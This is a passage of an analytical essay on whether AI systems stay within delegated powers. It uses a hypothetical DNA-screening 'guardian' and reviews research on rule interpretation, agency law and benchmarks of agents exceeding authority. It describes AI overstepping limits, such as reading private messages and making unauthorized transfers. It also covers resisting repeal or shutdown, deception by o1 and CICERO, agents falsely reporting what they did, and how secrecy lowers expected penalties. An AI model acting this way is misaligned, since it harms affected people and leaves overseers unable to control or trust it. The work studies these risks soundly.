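For a delegator, an interpreter that reads a mandate differently from one day to the next may be as troublesome as one that reads it too broadly. He and colleagues measured disagreement among their models with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If a share $p$ of the models answer that a reply complies and the rest answer that it does not, the entropy is

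$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 0 when the models all agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five models, a split of four to one gives 0.72 and a split of three to two gives 0.97. Suppose the models judge ten replies and agree on six, split four to one on three, and split three to two on the last. The average for the rule is then

$$\frac{6 \times 0 + 3 \times 0.72 + 0.97}{10} \approx 0.31.$$

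For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the replies. Agreement was lowest, at 6%, on a rule that replies must clearly recognize a right to equality and fair treatment. The rule doesn't specify whether a reply about fixing a printer, for example, has to mention equality.

Lawyers reduce this kind of disagreement with canons, which are rules of thumb for reading legal texts. He et al. took the five rules with the most disagreement and tested 12 canons and general methods on them, telling all the models to apply the same one each time.

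| What the reply must do | No instruction | Narrow | Broad | Most effective of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (a list excludes what it omits) |
| Indicate a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (every word adds something) |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (a list excludes what it omits) |
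| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (broad, tied with reading the parts as compatible) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (reading the parts as compatible) |

An instruction usually made the models agree more, but no single instruction was best for every rule. Under the canon that a list excludes whatever it omits, "screen" and "block" would be the guardian's only powers in the sample mandate. That canon worked best on the rule about human control. The narrow instruction also made readings of that rule more consistent, but the broad one did not. The experiment measured only agreement, and five models can agree on a reading that the drafters would have rejected.

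He and colleagues also trained a small model to reword rules. They rewarded it when one Qwen model reached the same judgment under all 12 methods of interpretation and when the new text stayed close to the original. One rule required replies to "minimize overall threats to humanity". Its average entropy was 0.413, about what you would get if one of the 12 methods gave a different judgment from the rest on every reply. In the new version, the chatbot had to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and the entropy fell to 0.033, as if one method differed on about 8% of replies.

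People who compared the two versions judged that the meaning had mostly survived. This would be the wrong kind of success for a guardian, because the new rule is at least as open-ended as the old one and now refers to "actions". Every interpreter might agree that it covers halting AI research. He et al. acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule will do what its drafters intended. An earlier attempt, which did not reward staying close to the original rule, turned a rule about long-term risks to humanity into a demand that every reply include an original song or rhyme promoting safe behavior.

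### Duties and powers

All 56 rules in the study impose duties on a chatbot. A duty is something a delegate must or must not do, whereas a power is something it may do, usually to somebody else. A system that broadly reads a duty such as "respect everyone's privacy" leaves more of people's lives alone, but one that broadly reads a power such as "screen orders" looks at more of what they do.

A model that reads duties broadly may read every text broadly, in which case it would also find large powers in a mandate. Or it may be cautious and prefer whichever reading is less likely to get it into trouble, in which case it would read its powers narrowly. The results of He and colleagues fit both explanations.

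A duty to prevent something is harder to classify. It restrains the delegate in one sense, by forbidding inaction, but the more harms it covers, the more the delegate has to do. A delegate that lacks the means may conclude that someone must have meant it to have them. GPT-4 reasoned roughly this way in the elevator. Lawyers resist this inference by asking separately where the power comes from. The experiment with the 56 rules never required the models to ask this, and a chatbot that reads "minimize existential risks" very broadly can still only write a reply.

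The five models were also of moderate size even by 2025 standards, and much stronger ones now exist. Greater capability could change the result in either direction, because stronger models may be better at finding a rule's limits and also at getting around them.

### Models as strict judges

Other experiments have found that language models follow the law more strictly than judges do. These build on earlier work with human judges. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) tested 31 American federal judges on a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying which way a weak precedent pointed and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons didn't mention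 the defendant's character.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy had no effect, so it behaved like the law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it act more like the professional judges, but none worked.

They later tested GPT-5 on a different kind of problem. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case that depended on which jurisdiction's law applied. Some judges had to use a fixed rule, which applies the law of the place of the accident. Others had to use a flexible standard, which applies the law of the place with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions.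 *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023), a later summary, adds that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide as if the old fixed rule still governed.

GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of cases, compared with 52% for the judges. That comparison counts every departure from the law as an error, which is a little harsh on judges who were using the discretion a standard allows. But some judges also made plain factual or legal mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by Posner.

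The largest of these comparisons is Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. It covers six experiments and about 50,000 decisions by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ordinary people and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the circumstances, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict a judge's decision rather than make one, but they remained far more rigid than people.

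Posner regards this rigidity as a weakness as well as a strength, and asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. But a rigid student might be a good choice for a guardian, since someone who gives a system power over the world's DNA orders probably doesn't want it to set aside a limit because the circumstances seem to call for it.

### Clear rules and vague ones

Models leaned toward purpose in one study and applied the law mechanically in others, but the studies gave them very different texts. In the accident case, the fixed rule determines which law applies once you know where the car crashed. Even the flexible standard comes with court decisions that list what to consider, such as where the parties live and where the injury happened. The existential-risk rule has no comparable guidance. Its text gives even a strict reader little help in deciding whether a soup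 recipe "minimizes existential risks", so the obvious next step is to consider the rule's purpose.

Sympathy for a defendant also differs from a rule's purpose as a temptation to bend the rule. Sympathy usually lies outside the law, so a judge who ignores it follows the law more closely. A rule's purpose is part of the evidence of what the rule means, and even in Padfield, the minister lost because he had ignored the purpose of his statute. A model that never bends a rule out of pity might therefore still bend one to prevent a disaster, and a guardian would face much more pressure to be effective than to be kind.

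If this account is right, a model's strictness would depend on how the drafters worded each part of the mandate. In the sample mandate, it would probably be strict about "screen" and "block". "Dangerous" is much less specific, so the model might rely on the aim of preventing pandemics to interpret it.

Katz and Zamir found that models switch between law and justice rather than weigh them. This is worrying for a guardian, whose developers may well tell it both to prevent catastrophes and to stay within its powers. A person would try to do some of each, but a model might follow only the instruction that seems more prominent. A sentence like "your mission is of the highest importance" in its operating instructions could then do more damage than its author expected. Nobody has shown that models respond this way to a mission, since Katz and Zamir asked about justice, but a developer could easily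 check.

Katz and Zamir also found that giving models precedents had little effect on their answers. This seems to conflict with Posner and Saran, who found that a precedent strongly affected their model. A precedent may matter when it supplies the law on a point and add little when a rule already does, though differences between the experiments could also explain the conflict. Either way, drafters who hope to keep a guardian modest by showing it the eviction case should first test whether that has any effect.

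### What training on case law teaches

Judges explain their decisions in published opinions by citing rules, precedents and policies, but the war crimes experiment suggests that they may leave out what actually influenced them. Posner attributes the rigidity of AI judges to models learning this "official story" of the law without seeing the motives behind it. If he is right, an AI could be more law-abiding than the people whose writing it learned from.

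But the official story doesn't settle how broadly to read a power. The majority and the dissent in the eviction case both make careful legal arguments. If a model is trained on the law reports, its training data includes both opinions, along with 40 years of decisions that deferred to agencies under *Chevron*.

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tested how models handle such disagreements. They collected 489 Supreme Court cases from 2005 to 2025, each with exactly one opinion for the Court and one dissent. With a law professor's help, they wrote 14 questions about a judge's philosophy, such as whether the judge thinks the content of the law depends on morality. Three people with legal training and several models answered the questions for each of 220 opinions. The models agreed with the people about as often as the people agreed with one another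 (69% of the time).

The researchers then gave the models the facts of a case and its central legal question, and asked how a particular justice would answer it, without naming the justice. In one version the models received no information about the justice, and in another they received a profile of the justice's philosophy built from earlier opinions.

| | Correct for the justice who wrote for the Court | Correct for the dissenter |
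|---|---|---|
| No profile | 91% | 9% |
| With a profile | 83% | 41% |

These are averages over ten models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Without a profile, a model can give only one answer to each case, so its two scores must add up to 100%. With the profile, the models' answers matched the dissenters' much more often, but on average they still got most dissents wrong. The best model on dissents, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 57% of them right.

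Training on case law therefore seems to give a model several ways of reading a statute, and the model can adopt another if someone describes it. A developer who wants a guardian to read its powers narrowly could specify a narrow interpretive philosophy and expect some effect. An operator who can edit the guardian's instructions could specify a broad one instead. If the guardian writes the instructions for its own subagents, it could choose their philosophy too.

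The models' strong preference for the Court's side offers only limited reassurance that they treat the majority's view as the law. The cases are public and many are famous, so the models may simply have learned the outcomes in training. They could not have learned the outcome of a dispute about a new guardian's powers that way. Siding with the majority also doesn't always mean reading a power narrowly, since the majority upheld the vaccine rule for health workers.

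Models are less likely to have memorized the outcomes of newer cases. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four models released in 2025 on every case argued in the Supreme Court's following term, including the tariff case. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, although the usual measures overstated their performance. A good forecast is only indirect evidence of how a model would read a mandate, because someone who knows the justices can predict that six of them will strike down a tariff without having any view about what "regulate" means.

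### Changing the wording of the question

In the experiments on judging, Katz and Zamir also found much less random variation in models' answers than in people's. But models can answer one version of a question the same way every time and still give a different answer to another version that means the same thing.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) used 138 insurance scenarios that 1,338 Americans had already judged. In one, a policy covers damage to a car's accessories, and an accident damages the owner's satellite navigation system. The researchers asked 14 open models and GPT-4 whether the insurance covered the loss, and worded each question in nine ways. They asked "yes or no" and "no or yes", asked whether the loss was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and swapped the order of two options. These small changes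 could produce very different conclusions. At best, the models' answers were moderately correlated with people's.

Carissa Chen, a doctoral student in economics at Harvard, found similar problems in commercial models. According to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, Chen put 100 questions of the kind textualist judges ask to 16 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in more than 800,000 queries. The answers changed over time and when Chen added irrelevant information. For example, telling a model that red is the best color affected its answer on whether a tomato is a vegetable. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein likewise show in *Generative Misinterpretation* that small changes to a prompt, a model or its settings can reverse the answers some scholars and judges had obtained from models about real legal disputes.

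Newer models may be more consistent than these, and some of the wordings are tricky enough that they might mislead people too. Chen's models also tended to agree on easy questions, such as whether a car is a vehicle. Nearly everyone would likewise call the smallpox genome dangerous. The problem would be unfamiliar sequences and borderline powers, where a guardian most needs a stable reading.

As Purushothama and colleagues point out, someone with an interest in the answer could exploit this sensitivity. A lawyer could try different wordings until the model agreed. A guardian would be even better placed to do this, because it would usually write the question itself. Suppose it wants to know whether it may demand a laboratory's staff list. Each wording has a 5% chance of producing the answer "yes", and the guardian tries 20. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one "yes" is

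$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

This can happen even when the guardian is honest. A system that keeps rethinking a problem until it finds a way forward will try many wordings as part of its ordinary work, and stop at the one that lets it proceed.

The drafters could write the question in advance and require the guardian to use it for every act. They could also prepare 20 versions of the question and allow the act only if all of them produce a "yes". That would make the guardian more cautious, but it would also rule out some acts that are within its powers. A less strict rule would refer the matter to a person whenever the answers differ. An outsider could still influence the answers through the description of the facts, which nobody can write in advance.

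### Testing a delegated power

None of these experiments tests how far a model takes a limited power to extend, and none repeats the babysitter survey with models instead of people. Both would be easy to do. If a model accepted the amusement park and the alligator, its training on judicial opinions would not have made it read delegated authority more narrowly than most people do.

Researchers could separate breadth from caution by putting the same words in a power and in a prohibition. For example, they could tell one group of models that a system *may* block orders for synthetic DNA, and another that it *must not*. They would then ask both groups whether "synthetic DNA" includes synthetic RNA, a closely related molecule that carries the genes of many viruses. The two groups' answers would together distinguish four habits.

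| How the model reads | Does "may block" cover RNA? | Does "must not block" cover RNA? |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly by the words | No | No |
| Generously, by the purpose | Yes | Yes |
| To limit itself | No | Yes |
| To free itself | Yes | No |

A delegator would probably want a model to have the habit of self-limitation, and should worry most about the opposite habit. The study of 56 rules could not distinguish the two because it included no grants of power. One example would prove little, since a model might have its own reasons for treating RNA as a kind of DNA. Researchers would need many pairs on different subjects, and should repeat each pair with different wordings and stakes. A model that limits itself when the worst outcome is a delayed package might read the same words differently when the scenario mentions a million deaths.

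## Would an AI that understands its limits act within them?

Suppose a guardian passes every test of how it interprets its powers. It treats "may block" narrowly even in a scenario involving a million deaths, and it can explain why its mandate does not let it read a biologist's messages. It might still read the messages, because it can understand a limit without caring about it.

Oliver Wendell Holmes described a person who understands the law's limits but doesn't care about them for their own sake. In an 1897 lecture, "The Path of the Law", he said that anyone who wants to know what the law is should look at it as a "bad man" does. The bad man cares only about what the courts will do to him, so to him a duty to keep a contract means only that he must pay damages if he breaks it. Holmes wanted law students to stop confusing legal duties with moral ones, and was not recommending the bad man's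 character.

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this leaves out how rules look to the people who accept them. Someone watching a junction from outside could learn that cars will probably stop when the light turns red, but drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop and to criticize anyone who doesn't. Hart called the drivers' perspective the internal point of view. He also asked why lawyers should care more about the bad man than about the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone tells him what it is.

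The bad man and the puzzled man could get the same marks in a law exam. The bad man might even do better, since he has more reason to predict exactly what a court will do. They also behave alike whenever a violation would bring a certain and heavy penalty. So a guardian's legal skill and its good conduct under close supervision don't show which of the two it resembles. The difference appears when the guardian could gain a great deal by exceeding its powers without anyone finding out.

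### A limit as a cost, a goal or a filter

Designers can give an expected-utility maximizer a limit by attaching a penalty to breaking it. Let $g$ be the amount by which a forbidden act would lower the probability of catastrophe, $q$ the chance that the overseers detect the act, and $s$ the penalty, measured on the same scale. The system breaks the limit whenever

$$g > qs.$$

This is the bad man's calculation. Act (b) under the sample mandate is reading laboratory workers' private messages. If this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.10% to 0.09%, then $g$ is 0.0001, and if the overseers discover one such search in ten, any penalty above 0.001 deters it. But if the guardian comes to believe that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and that reading the messages would eliminate it, the penalty must exceed 0.5, so one illegal search must count as more than half as bad as the catastrophe.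 The guardian also gains from secrecy, because halving the chance of detection lowers the expected penalty as much as halving the penalty itself.

Penalties are even less effective against act (d), resisting repeal. A guardian that resists successfully leaves nobody able to punish it, so $q$ is close to zero and hardly any penalty is large enough to deter it.

Designers could instead make obedience part of what the system wants. If $V$ is the number of times it exceeds its powers and $w$ is the weight they give to each, the system maximizes

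$$P(\text{no catastrophe} \mid a) - w\,E[V \mid a].$$

Secret violations now count as much as open ones, but the guardian will still read the messages if the gain is greater than $w$. If the designers set $w$ so high that no gain could outweigh it, the guardian would hardly block anything, because there is always some chance that an order is not really "dangerous" and that blocking it would exceed the mandate.

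A system with this goal might also break a rule to prevent more violations of it. Suppose $V$ includes violations by other guardians, and the legislature plans to repeal the mandate and install a less careful system. Resisting repeal would be one violation that prevents many. By contrast, people who treat a promise as a reason for action usually keep it, even if breaking it would lead others to keep five promises.

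The remaining method is the filter lawyers use, in which the system chooses only from the set $M$ of authorized acts. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called rules like this "exclusionary reasons", meaning reasons not to act on certain other reasons. The filter removes (b) no matter how much the messages would reveal, and removes (d) because no power in the mandate covers it.

A maximizer behind a filter will still search hard for permitted acts that have the same effect as forbidden ones. For instance, the legislator leading the campaign for repeal may represent a town with a large university. The guardian isn't allowed to resist repeal, but it could clear that university's borderline orders slightly more readily, and the complaints behind the campaign would fade. Each clearance would look like an ordinary use of judgment, and only the reason for it would be improper. English courts would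 object to the purpose, as they did in *Padfield*. A filter would have to examine purposes too, which is difficult if the only evidence of a system's purpose is its own account.

### Do capable agents have to be maximizers?

Some AI researchers have argued that a sufficiently capable agent will become a coherent expected-utility maximizer, whatever its designers intended. If so, a limit that simply rules out certain options might not last, because the agent would eventually weigh it against its other goals.

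The argument starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences satisfy four conditions, it behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. The agent must be able to compare any two options (completeness), and its preferences must not run in circles (transitivity). The other two conditions, continuity and independence, govern how it compares gambles. The coherence argument adds that agents who break the conditions can suffer pointless losses. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps will have lost three pennies and be back with the option they started with. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an advanced AI would notice weaknesses like this and modify itself to remove them.

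A guardian with a filter can seem incoherent in this sense. Suppose it accepts a 1% chance of exceeding its powers when it blocks an order, because the block makes a catastrophe one in a million less likely. If exceeding its powers has a fixed cost $v$, its choice implies that

$$0.01\,v \le 10^{-6}, \quad\text{so}\quad v \le 10^{-4}.$$

By the same standard, the AI should knowingly exceed its powers for any gain greater than one in ten thousand. It refuses to, but according to the coherence argument, a smarter version would stop refusing.

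The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied in 2018 that coherence implies much less than this. Any behavior maximizes some utility function if the function can depend on everything that happens, not just on the final outcome. A robot that only twitches maximizes a function that gives a high score to histories in which it twitches. So we can't conclude from the theorem alone that an agent will seek power or resources. In the example above, the guardian may put different values on exceeding its powers by mistake and exceeding them knowingly. The four conditions allow this, and criminal law makes the same distinction.

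The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in 2023 and argued that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid pointless losses. The theorems assume, for example, that an agent's preferences are complete. Suppose an agent has no preference between plans A and B, and also none between B and A+, a slightly improved version of A. It could swap A+ for B, then B for A, and end up worse off. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this loss, while keeping its incomplete preferences, by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down.

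Thornley has also proposed creating such gaps deliberately, so that an agent has no preference about how long it runs before shutdown. Such a guardian would not spend resources to delay its own repeal, which would resolve most of (d). However, developers may not be able to reliably train a very capable system to have such preferences.

I find these replies convincing as far as they go.

They show that capability need not turn an agent into a maximizer of outcomes, but developers could still build one by accident. Developers train agents largely by rewarding finished tasks, and an agent that has learned to finish tasks can treat a limit as one more obstacle. Experiments are needed to find out how far this happens in practice.

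### Exceeding a mandate in good faith

A guardian with the puzzled man's attitude could still expand its role, because every general rule leaves some cases unclear, and whoever applies the rule has to decide them. Hart's example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers an ordinary car but may or may not cover a bicycle or roller skates. A sincere rule-follower makes a choice about such cases and then faithfully follows the rule as it now understands it.

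Suppose the guardian looks up who is buying a sequence, which its mandate probably allows as part of screening. The buyer is a university, so the guardian looks up the researcher who will receive the DNA, and then a close collaborator at another laboratory. A public post mentions a shared folder of plans for the experiment, and the folder refers to a conversation by private message. Each step is only a little more intrusive than the last, but the guardian has arrived at (b). It went wrong by comparing each act with the previous one instead of with the words of the mandate.

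Honest mistakes may also tend to favor broader powers. When the guardian decides that it has a power, it uses it and moves on, but when it decides that it lacks one, the next frightening order gives it a reason to reconsider. The internal point of view applies to the whole mandate, including the instruction to prevent the release of pathogens, so a guardian that takes its duties more seriously doesn't necessarily read its powers more narrowly. The officials who banned evictions during the pandemic may well have believed that the law allowed it, and checking their sincerity would not have revealed the problem.

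Act (d) is harder to reach this way, because neither sentence of the mandate supports it. But a guardian could honestly doubt whether a repeal was valid, for example if it suspected a procedural flaw in the vote or a forged notice. If it kept blocking orders while it investigated, it would in effect be resisting repeal. The drafters could name the official whose notice ends the mandate and require the guardian to stop blocking orders first and raise its doubts afterward.

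### Building respect for limits into an AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose designing AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when the people they work for tell them to. They worry about "AI henchmen" loyal to their users and indifferent to everyone else's legal rights. They also propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights.

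This would help with (b), since the law generally forbids people to intercept private messages without authority. The guardian would refuse to read them even if its overseers asked. But a delegate can exceed its powers without doing anything that would be illegal for a private person. A law-following guardian would have to respect the limits of its mandate if the mandate is a statute, but if it is only a company's written instructions, exceeding it may not break any law.

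*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) argues that earlier commentators have treated law as an umpire that penalizes bad conduct by AI, when it could also be a coach that guides AI's conduct. Agency law, for example, limits an agent to what it can reasonably infer that the principal wants, and it has detailed rules for drawing that inference. Under one of these rules, permission for particular acts tends to show that the principal did not intend a more general permission. The sample mandate's permission to "screen" and "block" is therefore evidence against any wider power.

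An agent that should realize its instructions have conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act until it has asked for clarification. A guardian that was unsure about (b) could not simply pick the reading it found more likely, because it would have no authority to act while in doubt.

*Governing AI Agents* gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, what kinds of deals are acceptable or when to report back. Agency law fills some of this gap by requiring agents to disclose facts that the principal, here the user, would want to know. But Kolt points out that it is unclear how to establish what an AI agent "knows".

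Two rules of agency law weaken this approach for a guardian. One gives agents some extra authority in emergencies, and the other lets a principal approve an unauthorized act afterward. The emergency rule traditionally applies only when something unforeseen has happened and the agent can't practicably reach the principal, so a guardian that can reach its overseers could not use it to justify (b). Later approval is more tempting, because a guardian might expect its overseers to forgive a search that stopped a pandemic. The drafters should probably rule such approval out. Neither rule helps justify (d), because a principal who repeals the mandate has made its wishes as clear as it can.

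Boeglin assumes for now that AI should generally not serve as humanity's guardian, in the legal sense of someone who makes decisions for a person unable to make them. An AI in that role would regularly substitute its judgment for people's wishes. A narrow mandate is meant to avoid this, but an AI that resisted the repeal of its mandate would be acting as a guardian anyway.

An AI can consult these rules and still not follow them. In a 2024 OpenAI test, researchers told the company's o1 model to maximize economic growth "at all cost", and it planned to mislead a fictional city planner into thinking that it shared the planner's commitment to sustainability. Boeglin observes that if o1 had checked the plan against an agent's duties, it would have found breaches of good faith and loyalty. But o1 would have dropped the plan only if it treated those duties as reasons to do so.

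Boeglin suggests giving an AI a motive to stay within its limits by modeling its rewards on legal remedies. Disgorgement makes wrongdoers give up their gains, and punitive damages leave them worse off than if they had behaved. CICERO, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, deceived other players on the way to winning, even though Meta had trained it to be honest. Boeglin thinks it might have stayed honest if it had received no reward for winning by deception.

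Such rewards can work only when the trainers detect the deception. If they caught half of CICERO's lies and cancelled the resulting wins, they would still reward lying the other half of the time. If they caught every lie, a model with honesty among its goals would behave the same throughout training as a model whose only goal was reward, so the trainers could not tell from the rewards which one they had produced.

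In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that states the filter plainly. A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, and it must accept being shut down. These two requirements would cover (b) and (d) quite well, though Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The next month, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

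### How often agents exceed their authority

People give current AI agents access to their inboxes, files and money, though nobody has given one power over the world's DNA orders. Researchers have begun to measure whether these agents stay within their instructions.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an AI agent had exceeded its instructions. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. The agent posts the user's code there without permission to post anything. The researchers left such acts technically possible and provided a simulated user who would answer questions. They ran each task once with each of 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and surrounding software.

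Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. The tasks came from known failures and put pressure on the agent, so these rates don't estimate how often agents would exceed their authority in everyday use. But Zhang and colleagues counted only acts they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others.

The agents overstepped their limits at almost the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%). This suggests that too little thinking was not the main cause, although the agents may have spent the extra effort on the task and not on its limits. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they also overstepped about as often when the act would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%). In another 87 pairs, ordinary pressures led to violations more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions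 planted in the agent's surroundings did (17.6%). That is discouraging for a guardian, because the strongest pressure on it would usually come from a real and frightening order and not from an attacker.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may have helped, since the simulated user refused any unauthorized act that an agent proposed. But the difference may also arise because more cautious agents ask more often.

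Some of these agents may not have understood where their authority ended. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of telling agents what the user had authorized. In a typical scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and the agent deletes the junk along with the only copy of some important access credentials. They wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that only one stated what the user had authorized. They ran both in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with three models.

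| Model | Went too far with the scope stated | Went too far without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0 of 76 (0.0%) | 13 of 76 (17.1%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 16 of 76 (21.1%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 12 of 76 (15.8%) |

Models that mostly respect a limit when they can read it look more like the puzzled man than the bad man. This is a good reason to write the limits into a mandate, but the effect of doing so varies a lot. When Qu and colleagues tested GLM-4.6 on their full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording and other features, stating the scope made a difference of only 2.6 percentage points.

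The software around the model mattered more. In about 7,500 runs, agents went too far in 0.2% to 4.5% of cases in OpenHands, a system that asks before continuing, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of cases in three more permissive products. Sonnet 4.6 went too far in 1.1% of cases in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. The model's training was the same in both, so a developer who tests only the model can't establish that a guardian will stay within its powers. Agents in OpenHands also completed slightly more of their tasks than those in Claude Code, so their restraint didn't come from doing less work.

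*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark that comes closest to separating what an agent knows from how it acts. It has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair, but should refuse or ask on the other because of a single change, such as a missing detail or a failed check. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were correct 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should have held back. Models that could do a task were, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back correctly on the other task in the pair.

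In 97 of the pairs, the agent could discover the problem only while working. When agents failed to hold back in these tasks, the warning had already appeared in their results 74% of the time. That figure overstates how often agents knowingly went ahead, because a model can receive a warning without recognizing what it means. This is a less plausible explanation in another part of the benchmark, where GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required check was unavailable and then made unauthorized $500 transfers. A clearer test would ask a model in one session whether an act was within its authority, give it the chance to perform the act in another, and count only the acts it had judged to be forbidden.

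Liu and colleagues also found that in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user that it had not. Newer models may do better on all these measures, but a false report from a guardian would be especially serious, because its overseers would often have little other evidence of what it had done.

Users describe similar behavior outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent carrying out a task in a way its user didn't expect. Of these, 15.7% concerned the limits of the agent's authority. The largest group, at 7.5%, described agents doing work outside the task. Only 1.2% described agents that asked for permission too often. *Babysitting AI Agents* emphasizes that these figures don't measure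 how common each failure is. People are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than about an unnecessary question.

Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to rate examples of the failures. The users expected the most serious kinds, including bypassing security controls and taking major steps without asking, to be the hardest to notice. Act (b) would fit that description well. A biologist whose messages the guardian had read would probably see nothing unusual, and so have no reason to complain.

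## Who would enforce the limits?

A biologist can't take the guardian to court for reading her messages if she never learns that it did, however clearly the search exceeded its powers. Five conditions must hold before a court can make a delegate obey a limit it has ignored.

1. Someone notices the breach.
2. The law lets that person sue.
3. An independent reviewer understands what the delegate did.
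4. The delegate obeys the reviewer's order.
5. The order comes in time to prevent the harm, or someone can undo it.

Let $p_1$ be the chance that the first condition holds, and let each later $p_i$ be the chance that its condition holds when the earlier ones do. The chance that enforcement works is

$$p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5.$$

Even if each probability is 80%, the product is only about 33%. If an act like (b) has a 5% chance of coming to light, the product falls to about 2%, and better judges would hardly raise it.

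### Noticing a breach and going to court

American federal courts hear a case only from someone with standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Such an injury is hard to prove when the government acts in secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They regularly spoke to people the government was likely to monitor, and some had started flying abroad to avoid using the phone. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that they lacked standing, because they could not show that the government had intercepted their calls or was certain to do so soon.

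A few months later Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, leaked an order that required a Verizon company to hand over records of its customers' calls. The ACLU was a customer, so it could show an injury from this separate program. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorized the program, which had been running for years. The court could enforce the limit only because an insider had leaked the secret order.

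The drafters of a guardian's mandate shouldn't rely on leaks to expose breaches. They could require the guardian to tell people when it has looked at their data, after a delay if the search concerned a real suspect. They should also require its actions to be recorded on equipment it can't alter, since a guardian that breaks a limit might leave the breach out of its own log, just as some agents in the AgentAbstain tests denied what they had done. An inspector with access to the records would not have to wait for a victim to come forward.

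Sometimes people know about a breach and still can't sue. In *Mullins v. Doe* (2026), the Supreme Court considered a statute that lets people from countries in crisis stay in the United States and bars judicial review of the government's decision to end a country's protection. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Emphasizes That Threshold Questions Can Reshape Regulatory Litigation* (2026), the Court held that the bar also covers non-constitutional challenges to the procedures behind the decision. In *Anisminic*, the House of Lords had reviewed a decision despite a similar clause. A drafter might well add such a clause to a guardian's mandate to keep its screening methods out of court and away from attackers, but this would remove the second condition almost entirely.

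Jacobi and Monast describe another obstacle in *Unlawful but Unreviewable*. In three 2025 cases, panels of the D.C. Circuit held that plaintiffs could not recast a claim that the executive had exceeded a statute as a constitutional claim. The judges worried that plaintiffs would otherwise avoid the limits on statutory claims by relabeling them. But those limits are strict, especially after *NRC v. Texas*, so Jacobi and Monast argue that some acts no statute authorizes could escape review altogether.

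### Making the delegate explain itself

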